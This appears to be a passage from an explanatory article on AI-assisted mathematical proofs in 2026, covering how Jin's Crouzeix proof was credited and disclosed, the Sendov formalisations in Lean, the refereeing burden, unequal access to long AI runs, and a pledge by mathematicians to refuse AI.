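Jin is the only author of the first proof, and specialists cite it that way. The reference list of *On the abstract approach to spectral constants* credits separate proofs to Jin, to Lorist and Schwenninger, and to Luo, and doesn't mention a model. Weisstein instead wrote on MathWorld that Jin gave the proof "with the key argument generated by GPT-5.6 Sol". In July, OpenAI had credited its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture entirely to a model.

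The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, is an attempt by mathematicians to agree on norms for AI in mathematics. One norm is that nobody should name an AI model as the author of a proof. AI companies and some mathematicians object to this norm, according to Scientific American. Jin's preprint satisfies it, since the preprint discloses ChatGPT's part but doesn't list ChatGPT as an author.

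Crouzeix gave most of the credit to AI. In O'Loughlin's puzzle, however, nine of the ten pieces belong to people who worked on the problem before 2026, which implies that they deserve a large share. Schwenninger made the same point about both proofs, telling ter Denge, "You never solve a problem like this on your own", and suggesting that the AI in Jin's run had probably built on earlier research.

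The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications' *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* lists among the declaration's concerns that models produce results without citing the human work behind them. Whether those citations are added depends on the person who writes up the result. Jin cited the earlier specialists, but OpenAI's cycle double cover paper did not cite a 1983 article that Bloom found to contain the paper's main ideas.

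Wick proposes an interim rule that researchers could follow without waiting for journals. They would name the model and the mode, publish the prompt or its substance, and say which steps people have checked independently. Wick considers Jin's repository unusually transparent.

The disclosure by Lorist and Schwenninger is a useful comparison. Besides naming the model, they describe the observation that came out of the sessions. For each power n, it concerns the difference between two vectors,

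Φ(fⁿ⁺¹)*f(A)x and ‖f(A)‖ Φ(fⁿ)*x.

The same quantity that appears in the estimate for the first power bounds this difference for every n. From this bound they obtained a preliminary result and later abstracted their lemma. They wrote and verified the final proof themselves, so a reader can identify the borrowed idea quite precisely. But the paper does not include the prompts, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the idea the prompts already contained.

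The rule matters most to people without a permanent job. Wick is thinking of a postdoc who must describe such a result on a CV or in a job talk before any hiring committee has a policy. An argument that used to take an expert six months may count for much less if an AI system can routinely produce similar ones. In the China Newsweek report on 网易, Greenbaum also expects mathematicians to judge one another differently, because they used to make their names by solving long-open problems.

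Established outlets in China featured the doctor most prominently. China Newsweek's headline translates as "Union Hospital doctor cracks 22-year-old maths problem", although Crouzeix gives the main credit to AI in the article. Yicai Global began its one-paragraph report with Jin's hospital post and lack of formal training. China Newsweek was otherwise careful, describing all three preprints as claimed proofs and interviewing several mathematicians before reporting that they accepted Jin's proof.

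### Is something lost?

The mathematician Oliver Knill reacted most angrily to Jin's proof. In *Crouzeix-Conjecture has fallen*, published on Quantum Calculus, he calls the conjecture "a beautiful problem, now reduced to junk" by sixteen hours of ChatGPT, and compares AI to a cancer that eats away such problems. He concedes that people can still digest and verify this proof.

Crouzeix, who had worked on the problem longest, however, told China Newsweek that he was very satisfied. The mathematics since July also makes "junk" seem a poor description. Within four months, people had used the two proofs to find the exact constant for the quantum annulus, identify the matrices that attain the ratio 2, and settle the conjecture of Clouâtre, Ostermann and Ransford.

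Other mathematicians have answered the same complaint when discussing other results. In July, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem, and several leading mathematicians then worked out together on a blog why the conjecture was false. Scientific American reports that Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, called this "only a happy story" because people ended up understanding more. A mathematician named Engel told Quanta Magazine that without another AI discovery, "maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer".

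These answers are more satisfying for people who mainly want to know what is true than for people who want to discover it themselves. Zhiwei Yun of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expressed the second group's concern in a line that Geordie Williamson quoted at the start of a congress talk: "AI is destroying my journey." Williamson has written papers with AI companies and is among the more enthusiastic users of AI, but told Scientific American that he would press a button to make it go away if he had one.

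A follow-up problem does not fully replace a solved one either. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen expresses awe at an AI result in quantum computing theory but wonders what happens once AI has answered the handful of favourite problems that have occupied the last fifteen years. Yuen writes that there are many nice problems, but it is not so easy to find a favourite. For people working on numerical ranges, the natural next favourite was the complete version of Crouzeix's conjecture, which was settled less than two months after Jin's preprint.

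At the Quebec workshop, Schwenninger, who gained a theorem from the proof, noticed a strange atmosphere of delight at the solution and fear of becoming redundant. Schwenninger does not expect that to happen quickly, but told ter Denge that it felt a little like the end of an era in which a mathematician could quietly sit and think about such problems.

### Sendov's conjecture in the same summer

The other beautiful problem on Knill's list is Sendov's conjecture, which concerns how far a zero of a polynomial can be from the nearest zero of its derivative. Lech Mazur proved it in August with the help of AI. Mazur also supplied a Lean version of 92,816 lines in 1,160 files, according to Reservoir's *Sendov's conjecture in Lean*.

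Tao, who in 2022 had proved the conjecture for polynomials of sufficiently high degree, then rewrote the argument for human readers. MathWorld dates his post to 12 August. The rewritten proof assumes that a counterexample exists and derives two inequalities that cannot both hold if the degree is at least 5. A shorter argument covers lower degrees. For each degree from 5 to 100, the last numerical step is a separate exact check.

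A Lean version of Tao's account takes 15,152 lines, about a sixth as many as Mazur's. It also proves the Phelps–Rodriguez conjecture, which gives the exact conditions under which the distance can reach its maximum of 1. The two versions share no code, so each is a separate check of the theorem.

This is close to the division of labour Vakil hopes for, in which AI helps find the proof and an expert makes sense of it. Specialists could follow Jin's short proof of Crouzeix's conjecture directly, so it needed less explanation.

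The shorter Lean version meets all three of Wick's requirements. It credits Mazur with priority for both the proof and its formalisation, and attributes one boundary case to a theorem that Rubinstein proved in 1968. Claude Opus 5 wrote essentially all the Lean code, while the human author supplied the informal proof, made the mathematical decisions and reviewed the output. The documentation on Reservoir states that the work has not been independently reviewed, and includes an edited transcript that keeps the dead ends.

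### Can anyone read it all?

At the end of their SIAM News article on Jin's proof, Townsend and Greenbaum say they expect people outside the profession to increasingly make major contributions with AI, while experts still do most of the checking. In the passage that Kottke quotes, they foresee a "golden age for results in applied mathematics", but worry about whether universities can absorb so many results or have time to digest them.

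Jin's preprint took little work to check by this standard, and few manuscripts will be as easy. OpenAI's October release began with 722 manuscripts, which would take a single reader about three years at one working day each.

Wick points out that the present system assumes, without anyone having had to say so, that substantial new mathematics is hard to produce. If it becomes easy, journals and departments will have to decide how many papers their referees can handle, how to reward them and how long an author should reasonably wait. Otherwise the system will fail junior researchers first, because they wait longest for a decision on their work and are least able to complain. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of mathematicians critical of AI, says that journals already face an "explosion" of submissions with AI coauthors, though it gives no figures.

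A formal proof saves mathematicians only some of the work, because someone still has to find out why the theorem is true and whether it matters. Yuen says the Lean proof of the quantum result "doesn't give me any understanding". In Philadelphia, Tao warned that mathematics was very close to a major result that no human could understand or explain.

### Who can afford a long run?

Wick sees three institutional problems: disclosure, refereeing and access. Access comes first, because whoever can run long searches will have the results that others referee and disclose. Pure mathematics used to need little equipment, so a mathematician at a modest college could in principle work on the same theorem as one at a famous university. Now some mathematicians can run parallel searches for weeks while others have a few hours with an ordinary chatbot, a gap Wick compares to having time on a supercomputer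 or having none.

Jin's own case suggests the opposite, since a hospital resident reached the result before any well-funded mathematics department did. Similarly, Liam Price, who was 23 and had no advanced mathematical training, solved a sixty-year-old problem with an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

When OpenAI released solutions to ten other problems around the beginning of August, it put the cost of each at under $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them. If one attempt in ten worked, a solution would cost up to $20,000, a serious expense for a department and more than most students could afford. OpenAI had also used an internal model that outsiders could not yet buy.

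One doctoral student told Scientific American about paying for an expensive Claude plan just to keep up. At the congress, Emily Riehl observed that industry collaborations and early access to the best models seemed to go mainly to well-connected, mostly male mathematicians. Naomi Sweeting, a new assistant professor at MIT, sees a "class divide" between enthusiasts at the top of the field and worried people with less job security.

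Some outsiders welcome the change. After the Jacobian result, Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, hailed the return of the "gentleman scientist". Fortune (2026) points out that the original gentleman scientists were rich, and reports that US federal funding for mathematics research has fallen by roughly 72 percent. PhD admissions at top research universities are down 15 percent this autumn. Amateurs with an AI subscription may gain while people who hoped to do mathematics for a living lose, so Jin's success does not settle Wick's concern about students and junior staff.

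### The pledge

In September, mathematicians who wanted to refuse AI altogether, or at least its makers, set up the Association for Human Mathematics. Proofs and Prompts, a blog that had opened in August and carried many critical essays, published the launch notice on 12 September in *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026).

The Association for Human Mathematics' *Members* sets out two public commitments that every member makes. Members will not work with commercial AI companies by giving them technical labour, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity, and they will not publish AI-generated mathematical texts, including referee reports and lecture notes. They can also choose to join an "AI-free caucus", whose members also promise not to use AI models in their research.

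The association had 808 members in early October, including 532 in the caucus. By 21 October it had 1,008, including 654 in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's mass release of manuscripts on 6 October probably helped recruitment. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* presents the revolt as a response to that release. Its headline ("More than a thousand mathematicians pledge not to use AI") is an overstatement, since about a third of the members have not promised to give up AI in their research.

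The pledge is about the AI industry and doesn't name any theorem. Its two general commitments would apparently have allowed Lorist and Schwenninger's work on Crouzeix's conjecture, because they used a commercial model but wrote their paper themselves. Only the caucus rule would have excluded it. It is less clear whether the general commitments would have allowed Jin's preprint, because ChatGPT helped with the exposition as well as the mathematics.

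Tao opposes refusing to use AI and wants mathematicians to set rules for its acceptable use before companies do. Michael Harris of Columbia University, a long-standing critic, thinks it is naive to expect companies to respect such rules and would rather mathematicians resist collectively, as screenwriters and graphic artists have done. O'Loughlin now uses ChatGPT for research and told China Newsweek that people who cannot use AI will be left behind. Sweeting, whose website states a personal no-AI policy, wants graduate students to know that they can do without it.

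A boycott by professional mathematicians also has limited reach. The association admits members of the mathematical research community from graduate level up, but Jin worked in a hospital and Luo at a technology company, and neither would have needed a mathematician's cooperation to run the model.
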